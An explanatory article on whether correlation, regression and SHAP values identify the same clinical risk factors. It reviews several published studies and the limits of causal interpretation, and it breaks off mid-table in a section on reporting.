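Balancing also changes the baseline for SHAP values. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 9% in an ordinary background dataset and 20% in a balanced one. For a patient with a predicted risk of 15%, the SHAP values add up to +6 percentage points with the first background and −5 with the second, because the patient's risk is above average for the hospital but below average for a group in which half the patients died.

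A balanced background can even reverse the ranking of the rare and common predictors. If a proportion p of the explained patients have a predictor and a proportion q of the background patients have it, its mean absolute SHAP value is

β × (p + q − 2pq)

The rare predictor is more common among patients who die, so balancing the background raises q from 1% to about 5%. The rare predictor's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.059 to 0.18, while the common predictor's stays at 0.15. If the team also balances the patients being explained, the rare predictor's value rises to 0.28, still with the same model and coefficients.

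An ordinary background is therefore better for explaining to a doctor why a patient's risk differs from that of other patients in the hospital. If it contains too few deaths, the team can use more background patients without changing the death rate. A balanced background may help with choosing variables or studying patients who died, but readers need to know its proportion of deaths to interpret the SHAP values.

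## Do correlation, regression and SHAP name the same risk factors in real patients?

Correlation, regression and SHAP usually identify some of the same risk factors. When researchers run several methods on the same patients, the strongest predictors, such as age, tend to appear on every list, while the weaker ones differ more between lists. Many lists differ because the researchers gave the methods different predictors or used different rules for what counts as a risk factor.

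### Three lists from one group of COVID-19 patients

*Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning* (Jensen, Zargari Marandi and colleagues, 2026) compared two machine-learning models with a Cox regression from an earlier paper on the same patients. The 2,625 patients were adults hospitalized with COVID-19 who had joined trials of antiviral treatments in 2020 and 2021. Within 90 days, 261 of them (9.9%) died.

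The two machine-learning models could use 107 predictors from the start of the trials. CatBoost, a type of boosted trees, predicted whether a patient would die within 90 days. The other model was a random survival forest, which is a random forest that takes the time of death into account. For the Cox regression, the researchers listed the nine statistically significant factors. For the other two models, they listed the ten predictors ranked highest by SHAP.

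| Appeared in | Factors |
|---|---|
| All three lists | age, interleukin-6 (a marker of inflammation), breathing support, viral antigen in the blood, viral RNA in the upper airway |
| Both machine-learning lists | lymphocyte count, D-dimer (a marker of blood clotting), early-warning score |
| Cox list only | African region, European region, infection before 2021, kidney filtration rate |
| CatBoost list only | white-cell count, alanine transaminase (a liver enzyme) |
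| Survival-forest list only | oxygen saturation, creatinine |

CatBoost and the survival forest shared eight of their ten factors, whereas two random selections of ten from 107 would share about one. Jensen and colleagues call the overlap among all three lists moderate and recommend focusing most on the five factors that appear in every list.

### Why the lists differ

The SHAP lists stop at ten predictors however many matter, but the Cox list could lengthen with more patients, because the number of significant predictors depends partly on the number of patients. In a logistic regression with uncorrelated predictors and as many patients and deaths as these trials had, a predictor becomes significant at the 5% level once its odds ratio reaches about 1.14 per standard deviation. With 300 patients and the same death rate, it would need an odds ratio of about 1.46.

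D-dimer is missing from the Cox list because the earlier analysis did not include it, so the list doesn't show whether D-dimer would have been important in the Cox regression.

The kidney results agree better than they appear to in the table. Laboratories calculate the filtration rate from creatinine, so the Cox regression and the survival forest both identified kidney function, but through different measures. CatBoost's top ten included neither measure.

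The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs, such as fast breathing and low oxygen saturation, and for needing extra oxygen. In the earlier Cox analysis, NEWS was significantly associated with death on its own but not after adjustment for other factors, yet it still ranked highly in the machine-learning models. Jensen and colleagues suggest that NEWS overlapped with breathing support, and that regularisation may explain the high ranking.

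A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an outcome depends only on breathing support, and NEWS has a correlation of 0.8 with breathing support. With both variables standardised and plenty of data, an ordinary linear regression gives breathing support a coefficient of 1 and NEWS a coefficient of 0. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 gives them coefficients of 0.53 and 0.25. The mean absolute SHAP value of NEWS is then almost half that of breathing support, although NEWS adds no information beyond breathing support. The penalised model does rely on NEWS, so SHAP describes the model correctly.

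Lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, may have dropped out of the Cox list because of a cut-off. Counts below 0.9 × 10⁹ cells per litre were associated with death in an early Cox model, but counts below 1.5 were not in the final model. Suppose that 40% of patients have counts below 0.9 and a 14% risk of death, while everyone else has a 7% risk. With the lower cut-off, the low-count group has twice the risk of the other patients. If another 40% of patients have counts between 0.9 and 1.5, the higher cut-off adds them to the low-count group and its risk falls to 10.5%, compared with 7% for the rest. Tree models learn their own cut-offs, so they can avoid this loss of information. The two Cox models may also have adjusted for different factors, so the cut-off explanation is plausible but unproven.

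Region and date of infection are harder to reconcile, because neither machine-learning model ranked them in its top 20. One possible reason is that North American hospitals recruited 78% of the patients, so each of the other regions was a small group and, like other uncommon predictors, would have a low mean absolute SHAP value.

Other predictors may also have replaced the date of infection. The survival forest's SHAP plot includes the Delta variant, which spread in 2021 and so partly indicates when a patient fell ill.

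### Similar accuracy from different models

CatBoost had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 in the 525 patients held back for testing, compared with 0.90 for the Cox regression. These figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier researchers built the Cox model from all 2,625 patients and did not test it on separate ones. Even so, the extra predictors and flexible trees seem to have made little difference to accuracy.

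The researchers also fitted a penalised logistic regression to the same 107 predictors. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on patients left out of its training, the regression had an area under the curve of 0.85, against 0.86 for CatBoost. Their composite scores, which were used to choose the best model, were also close, at 0.57 and 0.58. The comparison would have been much more informative if the researchers had also listed the regression's top predictors. Since both models had the same predictors, patients and outcome, any difference between the two lists would have come from the models.

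The lower ranks in the SHAP lists may also be unstable. CatBoost learned from 209 deaths and 107 predictors, or about two deaths per predictor, and the main comparison used a single split of the patients into training and test sets. Resampling the patients would have shown whether the tenth predictor clearly ranked above the eleventh.

Jensen and colleagues also tested predictions in a separate trial of 579 patients, 40 of whom died within 28 days. The area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.83. This was a useful test of prediction, but it did not test the CatBoost model or its list of risk factors, because it used another boosted-tree method, LightGBM, to predict death by day 28 instead of day 90.

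### Choosing SHAP over correlation in Lausanne

In *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction in Colorectal Surgery*, Xu, Deslarzes and colleagues (2026) studied 1,381 patients who had bowel surgery at Lausanne University Hospital between 2011 and 2022. They predicted seven outcomes, including wound infection, kidney problems and whether patients were moving about enough two days after surgery. They preferred SHAP to correlation because SHAP captures non-linear relationships and interactions, whereas correlation "is limited to assessing isolated linear associations".

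However, logistic regression was the best model for six of the seven outcomes, and Xu and colleagues do not mention adding curved or interaction terms. Without such terms, each SHAP value is just a coefficient times the patient's distance from the average, so SHAP could not show any curves or interactions. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* also uses SHAP to explain a logistic regression, and describes its SHAP plots as "a transparent visualization of the model's coefficients".

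SHAP still had one advantage over a correlation matrix in Lausanne, because it described predictors after adjustment for the others in the model. The regression coefficients do this too, and the researchers had standardised the numerical predictors, so readers could have compared the sizes of those coefficients directly. A table of coefficients with confidence intervals would also have shown the uncertainty, which the SHAP summary did not. SHAP would have been more useful for breaking down individual patients' predictions, but the main figure summarises whole groups.

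Correlation and SHAP may not have given very different rankings. The researchers found no pair of numerical predictors with a correlation above 0.8 and no sign of substantial collinearity. The weaker the correlations among predictors, the closer a linear model's SHAP ranking is to the ranking by correlation with the outcome. But correlations below 0.8 can still make the rankings differ, so the two would have to be compared to know whether they match.

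The exception was postoperative ileus, in which the bowel stops working normally after surgery. A support vector machine predicted it best, and this type of model can learn curves and interactions if the researchers choose a suitable setting. But the paper describes each predictor as either raising or lowering the predicted risk of ileus. Drinking more, for instance, lowered it. The paper reports no curve or interaction that a correlation matrix would have missed.

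### Reading the Lausanne SHAP results

For overall complications, the SHAP results list the absence of abdominal contamination as a strong contributor to lower risk and its presence as a contributor to higher risk. These two columns record the same yes-or-no fact, and a regression can divide one effect between them, so a reader should treat them as one group when ranking contamination against age or fluid intake.

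The direction of some effects is unclear. In the mobilisation model, higher fluid intake, older age and higher body mass index all raised the paper's "predicted risk", which could mean the chance of reaching the target of six hours' mobilisation or the chance of missing it. Under the first reading, older and heavier patients were more likely to reach the target. Under the second, patients who drank more were more likely to miss it. The first reading fits better, because the published precision and recall imply that about two-thirds of patients had the predicted outcome, and 60% reached the target.

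The table of patient characteristics could mislead readers in a similar way. It lists the frequency of diabetes as 88%, which is presumably the share of patients without diabetes. If the models also coded diabetes in reverse, their SHAP plots would show its effect in the wrong direction.

Several leading predictors, including fluid intake, mobilisation and weight change, were measured on the second day after surgery. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may result from early complications. A surgeon also could not use these models before the operation, when there is most time to prevent a complication.

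Weight change on day two was missing for 31% of patients, fluid intake for 23% and mobilisation for 22%. For each model, the researchers dropped every patient who was missing any of its variables. Six of the seven models used all three of these predictors, so each had at most 955 complete records. The number could have been as low as 324 if different patients were missing each measurement. The mobilisation model also used weight change before surgery, which was missing for 51%, so it had at most 674 complete records. The SHAP rankings for different outcomes may therefore describe different groups of patients.

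The models' performance varied widely, with areas under the curve of 0.89 for major complications, 0.81 for kidney problems and 0.64 for mobilisation in the results table. The mobilisation model correctly identified 98% of patients with the predicted outcome but only 19% of those without it, because it predicted the outcome for nearly everyone. The abstract reports different figures, including 0.93 for kidney problems. It also reports that complex models slightly outperformed simpler ones, although logistic regression performed best in six of the seven comparisons.

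Xu and colleagues say they used SHAP to make the predictions easier to interpret, given the models' limited performance. SHAP can help show why a model performs badly, but its ranking is weak evidence about what helps patients mobilise when the model barely separates those who mobilise from those who do not.

### A correlation matrix and two SHAP rankings

The metabolic syndrome study by Boitor and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because it reports correlations and SHAP rankings for the same ten predictors.

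| Predictor | Linear correlation with metabolic syndrome | In the SHAP top five of both models? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of gum pockets | strong, positive | yes |
| Cardiovascular risk | strong, positive | yes |
| Quality-of-life score | moderate, negative | yes |
| Gum disease index | moderate, positive | yes |
| Decayed, missing and filled teeth | not significant | yes |
| Gum bleeding | moderate, positive | no |
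| Loss of gum attachment | moderate, positive | no |
| Tooth brushing | moderate, negative | no |
| Dental check-ups | moderate, negative | no |
| Hardened neck arteries | not significant | no |

The two factors with the strongest correlations also ranked first and second by SHAP. Gum bleeding and loss of attachment may have ranked lower because they overlap with pocket depth and the gum disease index, which also measure gum disease. They add less information to a model that already uses those two measures.

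The boosted-tree model and the random forest both ranked cardiovascular risk second overall, but its effect on their predictions could differ for an individual patient. For one patient with metabolic syndrome, the boosted-tree model predicted a probability of 93% and the random forest 99%. The patient's cardiovascular risk score was 2, well below the average of 7.6. This low score reduced the boosted-tree prediction but increased the random forest's, so a doctor who asked whether cardiovascular risk contributed to the prediction would have received opposite answers depending on the model.

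Repeated records may be another explanation for the boosted-tree model's perfect test score, besides the overlap between cardiovascular risk and the definition of metabolic syndrome. The published counts suggest that the dataset may contain such records. There were 172 women and 124 men, and 168 patients had metabolic syndrome. These numbers are all multiples of four, as are all the counts for gum bleeding, pocket depth, tooth brushing and dental check-ups. If the counts were unrelated, the odds against this would be about 260,000 to one. In the paper's table, only the counts for hardened neck arteries are not multiples of four.

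The random forest's four mistakes fit the same pattern, because all four patients had a predicted probability of 58% and a cardiovascular risk score of 9. If each patient appears about four times, the study has roughly 74 different patients instead of 296, and a random split would have put copies of the same patient's record in both the training and test data. The paper does not mention repeated records, and only the original data could show whether there are any. Until someone checks, agreement between the correlations and the SHAP rankings is weak support for the risk factors.

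### Similar rankings, opposite effects

*Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2022) compared four models fitted to the same American intensive care patients. Three had similar areas under the curve: 0.871 for a random forest, 0.863 for AdaBoost (another method that combines trees) and 0.855 for logistic regression. Naive Bayes, which treats predictors as independent among patients with the same outcome, scored 0.816. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, ranked as the most important predictor in every model except AdaBoost.

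Body temperature was among the top 12 predictors in every model, but its effect differed between them. In the random forest, AdaBoost and logistic regression, low temperatures raised the predicted risk of death and high temperatures lowered it. In naive Bayes, temperatures below about 35.5°C or above about 38°C raised the predicted risk. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6°C, the fever was the second-largest reason for a lower predicted risk in the random forest and logistic regression, and the largest reason for a higher one in naive Bayes.

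The naive Bayes result makes more medical sense, although that model was the least accurate of the four. Logistic regression could not have produced the same pattern because it modelled the effect of temperature as a straight line. Its single coefficient averages the harm from low temperature and the harm from fever, much as a correlation coefficient does. The models also disagreed about a low white-cell count, which lowered another patient's predicted risk in logistic regression but raised it in AdaBoost.

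The four sets of SHAP values were not entirely comparable. Stenwig and colleagues allowed for correlation among predictors when they explained logistic regression, but used other SHAP procedures for the remaining models. Some differences in ranking could therefore come from the SHAP calculations. AdaBoost gave almost every patient a probability between 0.48 and 0.51, so the researchers compared its plots with those of the other models by shape rather than by the size of the SHAP values.

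### Comparing the results with expert opinion

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, examined two prediction problems in Queensland hospitals. One was whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days, and the other was whether an adult on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. For each, they compared SHAP values from XGBoost, LASSO coefficients, and a method called Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. Their published top-five lists overlap as follows:

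| Lists compared | Shared predictors, readmission | Shared predictors, deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LASSO | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| SHAP and neural network | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| LASSO and neural network | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

All three methods ranked the number of previous hospital stays first for readmission. For deterioration, oxygen saturation was the only predictor in all three top fives. Each explanation method was used with a different model, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the models and how much from the methods.

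Senior healthcare administrators had named five important predictors of readmission: previous hospital stays, previous emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and a stay longer than a day. Brankovic and colleagues report that the LASSO list included one of these and the other two lists included at least three each. The neural network's list clearly contains three. SHAP's list has two obvious matches, previous stays and length of stay. It reaches three only if a planned same-day admission counts as information about length of stay.

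The LASSO list contained only one expert predictor, partly because previous stays took two places, once as a count and once apparently as the square of that count. Combining the two would have freed a place for another predictor. The comparison therefore depends on both the model and how the researchers entered the data.

Expert opinion is useful for catching mistakes, but experts can leave out a good predictor. The deterioration lists included the number of recorded vital signs, which can predict deterioration well because nurses check patients more often when they are worried about them. Experts who named only bodily measurements would miss it.

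### What agreement proves

Sometimes the methods agree because they describe the same model. *A simple-to-use clinical nomogram to predict radiation esophagitis among esophageal cancer patients* reports that the directions of its SHAP values matched the odds ratios from its logistic regression. Both come from the same coefficients, so they had to match. The match shows that the software worked as expected, but it adds no further evidence about the patients.

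Agreement between different models is more informative. If a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression both rely heavily on age, that reliance is probably not a quirk of one algorithm, but it could still be a quirk of the sample. Suppose a large study measures 100 uncorrelated predictors that have no real association with death. About five would correlate significantly with death by chance. In a logistic regression with all 100, nearly the same five would be significant, and their SHAP values would rank near the top. Correlation, regression and SHAP would then agree on about five false risk factors, because all three were calculated from the same patients.

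Resampling can reveal some of this uncertainty. *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, a study of repeat knee injuries, refitted its models to 500 bootstrap samples and counted how often each predictor ranked in the top three and top five by SHAP. The researchers call the results exploratory because they trained the models on the full dataset, with no held-out patients.

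Resampling cannot correct a recording problem that affects the whole dataset. In *At-admission prediction of mortality and pulmonary embolism in an international cohort*, Mesinovic, Wong and colleagues (2024) used correlations, logistic regression, Cox regression and SHAP to study more than 800,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. Of the patients with a recorded pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or a related clot, 22.9% died, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the Cox regression, however, pulmonary embolism was associated with a lower risk of death. The researchers suggest that doctors may have detected these patients' problems earlier.

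South Africa contributed 432,596 patients, more than half the total, and none had a recorded embolism. With so many patients, embolisms much more likely went unrecorded in the South African data than never occurred. "No embolism" therefore partly means "treated in South Africa", a problem for every method that used this variable. Even if all four methods had given the same result for embolism, that result could have reflected where hospitals recorded it.

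Finding the same factors in new patients, with independently collected data, would be stronger evidence of a real association. The second COVID-19 trial gave Jensen and colleagues a chance to check their five shared factors this way. But it had only 40 deaths, so it could have confirmed strong associations more easily than the factors' ranking.

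## Can either method show what causes the outcome?

Neither method can identify what causes the outcome without outside knowledge or an experiment. Correlations and SHAP values both come from records of what happened to patients, but a causal claim is about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The same records can fit several causal explanations, and even an association that appears in every hospital may not be causal.

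### A treatment that helps but looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with an infection, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment reduces deaths in both groups:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 40 of 100 died (40%) |
| Mild illness | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
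| All patients | 125 of 500 died (25%) | 80 of 500 died (16%) |

Treated patients die more often overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

If the records omit severity, treatment has a correlation of +0.11 with death. A model with treatment as its only predictor predicts a 25% risk of death for treated patients, against an average of 20.5%, so the SHAP value of treatment for these patients is +4.5 percentage points. The correlation correctly describes the data, and the SHAP value correctly describes the model. But a manager who took them as proof of harm and stopped the treatment would expect mortality to fall to 16%, when it would rise to 25%.

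Severity is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the predictor and the outcome. Adding it to the model lets the model reproduce all four death rates. The SHAP values of treatment, in percentage points, are then:

| Patient | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | −4.0 | +1.25 |
| Severe, untreated | +4.75 | +1.75 |
| Mild, treated | −2.75 | +0.25 |
| Mild, untreated | +3.5 | −1.75 |

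Marginal SHAP now has the right sign but not quite the right size. Its values for treated and untreated patients differ by 8.75 points in severe illness and 6.25 in mild illness, while the true effects are 10 and 5. Conditional SHAP still makes the treatment look harmful, averaging +1.05 in treated patients and −1.05 in the others, because treated patients are more likely to have been severely ill. The correlation stays at +0.11 whichever variables the model includes.

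Even marginal SHAP gives the treatment the correct sign only if the hospital records severity accurately. Suppose staff misclassify the severity of one patient in five, regardless of treatment. Among patients recorded as severe, 28.5% of the treated and 25% of the untreated die, compared with 17.5% and 11.8% among those recorded as mild. The treatment again looks harmful in both groups, even though the model adjusts for recorded severity.

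Confounding of this kind is a particular risk when the predictors include treatments. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of people taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or weight loss, warns that its leading SHAP predictors may be markers of disease severity or treatment complexity. It also suggests that these predictors might help doctors adjust treatment, but only after further validation. Validation in new patients would test the model's predictions but would not remove the confounding.

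Random assignment would remove the confounding by severity. If a coin toss had decided who got the treatment, 17.5% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients would have died. The correlation would be −0.09 and the SHAP value for treated patients −3.75 percentage points, even with severity unrecorded. Both values would then correctly indicate that the treatment lowers the risk of death, because the hospital assigned it at random.

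### When adding predictors does not help

In reverse causation, the outcome, or an early stage of it, changes the predictor. Suppose 5% of people have an undiagnosed cancer, and 40% of them have recently lost weight, compared with 5% of everyone else. About 30% of the people who lost weight have cancer, compared with 3% of those who did not. Weight loss therefore predicts cancer well, but helping people regain weight would not prevent any of these cancers.

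Adding age or smoking to the model would not solve the problem. The model would have to include the cancer itself, which nobody has diagnosed yet. Researchers usually rely on timing instead, for example by using weights recorded several years before the diagnosis. The day-two measurements in the Lausanne surgery models may have a similar problem.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a research group on causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that flags a patient for sepsis mainly because of low blood pressure. The explanation shows only that the model used the reading, not what lowered the patient's blood pressure. A doctor would naturally infer that sepsis had lowered it, as sepsis often does, but bleeding or a drug could have done so and produced the same SHAP value.

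Adding a predictor can also create a false association if both the outcome and another predictor affect the added one. In the breakfast example, diabetes and carbohydrate both raise glucose, so carbohydrate, a suppressor, appears protective once glucose is in the model. Selecting patients by such a common effect can also create a false association, even if that variable never enters the model.

Carriero and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation of kidney disease. They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription as predictors. It had an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 in 100,000 new patients, and its predicted risks were accurate. Yet the SHAP plot showed older age lowering the predicted risk, even though age raises the risk of kidney disease in the simulation.

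The reversal came from studying only people in hospital. Suppose kidney disease affects 10% of older people and 5% of younger people, and 60% of those affected in both groups are admitted to hospital. Among people without kidney disease, 30% of the old and 5% of the young are admitted for other reasons. In the hospital, 18% of older patients but 39% of younger ones have kidney disease. Older age does predict a lower risk there, so a hospital would be right to keep age in the model. More predictors would remove the bias only if they captured the other illnesses that bring older people into hospital. Otherwise the researchers would need data on people who were not admitted.

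The same simulation produced two other misleading rankings. Smoking causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but it ranked last by SHAP because the model already included blood pressure. Leaving blood pressure out would have made smoking more prominent. Insulin ranked first, although it has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes causes both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, and the model had no variable for diabetes. Adding one would probably have made insulin unimportant in the model. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of the SHAP plot could become seriously ill.

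### Why coefficients in one regression mean different things

A regression that estimates one causal effect correctly can still mislead readers about the others. In the infection example, a model with severity, treatment and their interaction recovers the full effect of treatment, but only the direct effect of severity, which excludes the part that works through treatment. That direct effect is a rise in mortality of 25 percentage points in treated patients and 30 in untreated ones. The total effect of severity is only 23 points (32% mortality in severe patients against 9% in mild ones), because doctors treat severe patients more often.

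Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, describe the mistake of reading all the coefficients in a model alike. The name comes from the second table in many epidemiology papers, which lists adjusted results for every variable. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke:

log-odds of stroke = b₀ + b₁ × HIV + b₂ × smoking + b₃ × age

If age affects smoking, both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke, the HIV coefficient, b₁, measures the total effect of HIV on stroke. The smoking coefficient, b₂, leaves out any effect smoking has through HIV, and the age coefficient, b₃, leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

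If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still valid, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route from that factor to HIV. The smoking coefficient, however, is confounded. The age coefficient is also biased, because age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, so adjusting for smoking creates an association between them. The same regression can therefore contain a valid estimate for HIV and biased estimates for smoking and age, with nothing in the output to distinguish them.

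*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial for the causal diagram program DAGitty, concludes that researchers can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total causal effect. To estimate several effects, they need several regressions, each with its own adjustments. SHAP has the same problem because marginal SHAP values in a logistic regression depend on its coefficients. A SHAP plot of the stroke model would therefore show three different kinds of effect on the same axis.

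### Causal SHAP: learning the graph from the data

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. They represent it as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Carriero and colleagues point out that such a graph is rarely available for a clinical model with many predictors. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, therefore estimate the graph from the data:

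1. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent once it accounts for others, then works out the direction of as many remaining lines as it can.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow.
3. The software fills in absent predictors with values that fit the graph, so an absent effect responds to its causes.
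4. It weights each predictor's contribution by its estimated causal effect on the outcome, then rescales the values to add up to the prediction.

In one simulated dataset, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee, which had no effect on cancer. KernelSHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95 and stress 0.36, while Causal SHAP gave coffee zero. Ng and colleagues call the KernelSHAP value a misattribution, but the model presumably used coffee as a proxy, which Causal SHAP would hide.

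The results in patient data are much weaker. For irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, the researchers added predictors to a model one at a time, in order of importance, and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP had the highest area under the curve for both diseases, but it beat the next-best method by only 0.0005 and 0.0008, while results varied by about 0.02 between runs. The test also could not show whether the ranking was causal, because a good proxy improves predictions as much as a cause does.

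Causal SHAP assumes that no hidden variables affect the data. If severity were not recorded in the infection example, treatment would be the only predictor. Its SHAP value would still be +4.5 points, because the values must add up to the prediction.

Recording severity would not be enough either. Severity, treatment and death are all associated with each other, and the PC algorithm cannot determine from the associations which came first. Even if the researchers specify that death comes last, two graphs fit the data equally well. Treatment is estimated to lower mortality by 7.5 points if severity influences treatment, but to raise it by nine points if treatment influences severity. A doctor knows that staff assessed severity before choosing the treatment, but the data do not record that order.

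### cc-Shapley: removing bias from common effects

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", to deal with common effects. Ordinary conditional Shapley values measure how much information a predictor gives about the outcome among patients who have particular values of the other predictors. cc-Shapley measures this after an imagined intervention sets the other predictors to those values. In the breakfast example, setting a patient's glucose by intervention breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes. Carbohydrate then gives no information about diabetes and gets a value of zero. It still helps to interpret the glucose reading, but cc-Shapley attributes that contribution to glucose.

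In a second simulation, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values make it look protective. Both diabetes and body mass index raise the two blood-sugar measurements in the model, which creates the same bias as in the breakfast example. cc-Shapley restores the expected direction. The cc-Shapley value for body mass index equals its association with diabetes when considered alone, so a correlation matrix would also have shown the right direction.

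Martin and Haufe also simulated 3,000 linear systems with eight predictors each. When a second predictor was mostly a common effect, ordinary adjustment for it changed the first predictor's coefficient considerably, while the causal version barely changed it. An algorithm found the causal graphs without prior knowledge, but it relies on linear relationships and noise that does not follow a bell curve. For real measurements of eight proteins, the researchers used a published causal graph. In that data, cc-Shapley kept a slight positive association that ordinary Shapley values blurred or reversed.

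The method needs the correct causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes. It is also slow because, in the form that Martin and Haufe present, 20 predictors would require fitting about ten million pairs of models.

Removing bias from common effects does not remove confounding, even with the right graph. For a severely ill patient who had the treatment, the treatment's cc-Shapley value is the average of two differences. The first is between all treated patients and the overall average (25% against 20.5%, or +4.5 points). The second is between treated severe patients and all severe patients (30% against 32%, or −2 points). Their average is +1.25 points, the same misleading value as conditional SHAP.

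A wrong arrow in the causal graph can undo the correction. If someone drew the breakfast graph with high glucose causing diabetes, instead of diabetes raising glucose, Martin and Haufe's formulas would give carbohydrate the same protective-looking value as before, and the software could not detect the mistake. Causal SHAP values are therefore reliable only if the graph is correct, so a team that publishes them needs to defend each arrow.

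### Do black-box models need explanations?

It may be better not to show explanations if readers will interpret them causally whatever the caption says. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that causal readings are hard to avoid and can lead to two opposite mistakes. Doctors may trust a poor model because its explanation confirms what they already believe, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The kidney model could lead doctors to make the second mistake, since its predicted risks were accurate but older age appeared protective. The paper would base trust on validation, which tests predictions in other patients, and on impact studies, which test whether using the model improves decisions.

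Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, agree that models need rigorous evaluation and that explanations are generally not evidence of causal effects. They reject the idea that hospitals must choose between evaluation and explanation. They would rather train users than abandon explanations, and point out that few people want science to abandon significance tests even though many researchers misuse P values. They also argue that explanations suit health records better than images, because a clinician can judge whether glucose is a sensible reason for a prediction but cannot easily judge a single pixel.

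The best argument for these explanations is that they can help developers discard an implausible model before starting a clinical trial, which is slow and expensive. In an example from CHAI, a model correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour, but an explanation tool showed that it had used the patient's eyeball. A developer doesn't need to know what causes brain tumours to see that this model could fail on other scans.

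Plausibility is a less reliable test when the predictor is an ordinary clinical variable. A developer who rejected every model with a surprising direction would have rejected the kidney model. A model can also have sensible directions and still make a harmful treatment look helpful. Explanations are better at exposing inputs that should not be in the model, such as a test ordered after the diagnosis, than at showing whether an effect is real. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Developers have good reasons to look at SHAP values, but whether to show them to doctors at the bedside depends on what doctors do with them.

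### What clinicians do with a SHAP plot

A 2025 experiment tested this with 63 clinicians, most of them residents. Each used a decision-support system in three forms: its result alone, with a SHAP plot, and with both a SHAP plot and a written clinical interpretation. "Weight of advice" measures how far people move from their first answer towards the system's recommendation, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full acceptance.

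| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians clearly preferred more explanation and followed the advice more closely when they had it, but none of these scores shows whether their decisions improved. Weight of advice rises when a doctor accepts a recommendation, whether it is good or bad. The scores also cannot show whether clinicians understood the SHAP plot or interpreted it causally. A fluent note that wrongly explains the infection treatment as a cause of a patient's higher risk might score very well.

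The experiment did not test the written interpretation without the SHAP plot, so it cannot show whether clinicians needed the plot once they had the text. Trust and behaviour also did not always change together. Among the 20 clinicians from surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9, but weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments have measured the quality of decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values. No version reliably improved accuracy. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but barely changed the odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 0.99). Most cases concerned fraud, credit or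 income, so doctors might respond differently.

Evidence from physicians gives some reason for the same concern. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases. They paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but looked no more at the explanations for the unsafe ones. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they looked at them, which is a good reason to be wary of satisfaction scores.

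A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 used text explanations and example images instead of SHAP. According to Digital Health Insights, primary care physicians and people without clinical training diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. Explanations written by a language model increased confidence even when the prediction was wrong. Participants also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before making their own assessment, so asking physicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the explanation might reduce this reliance.

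A pilot study of clinicians did find that explanations of individual predictions improved diagnostic accuracy. The effect probably depends on the task, the type of explanation and how often the model is wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether SHAP plots help its doctors would need to compare their decisions with and without the plots, including in cases where the model is wrong.

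## How should an explanation be checked and reported?

Before computing any SHAP values, a research team should decide what it wants to find out. Association, reliance, added information and cause each call for a different method, and each method has its own main hazard:

| Question | Suitable method | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
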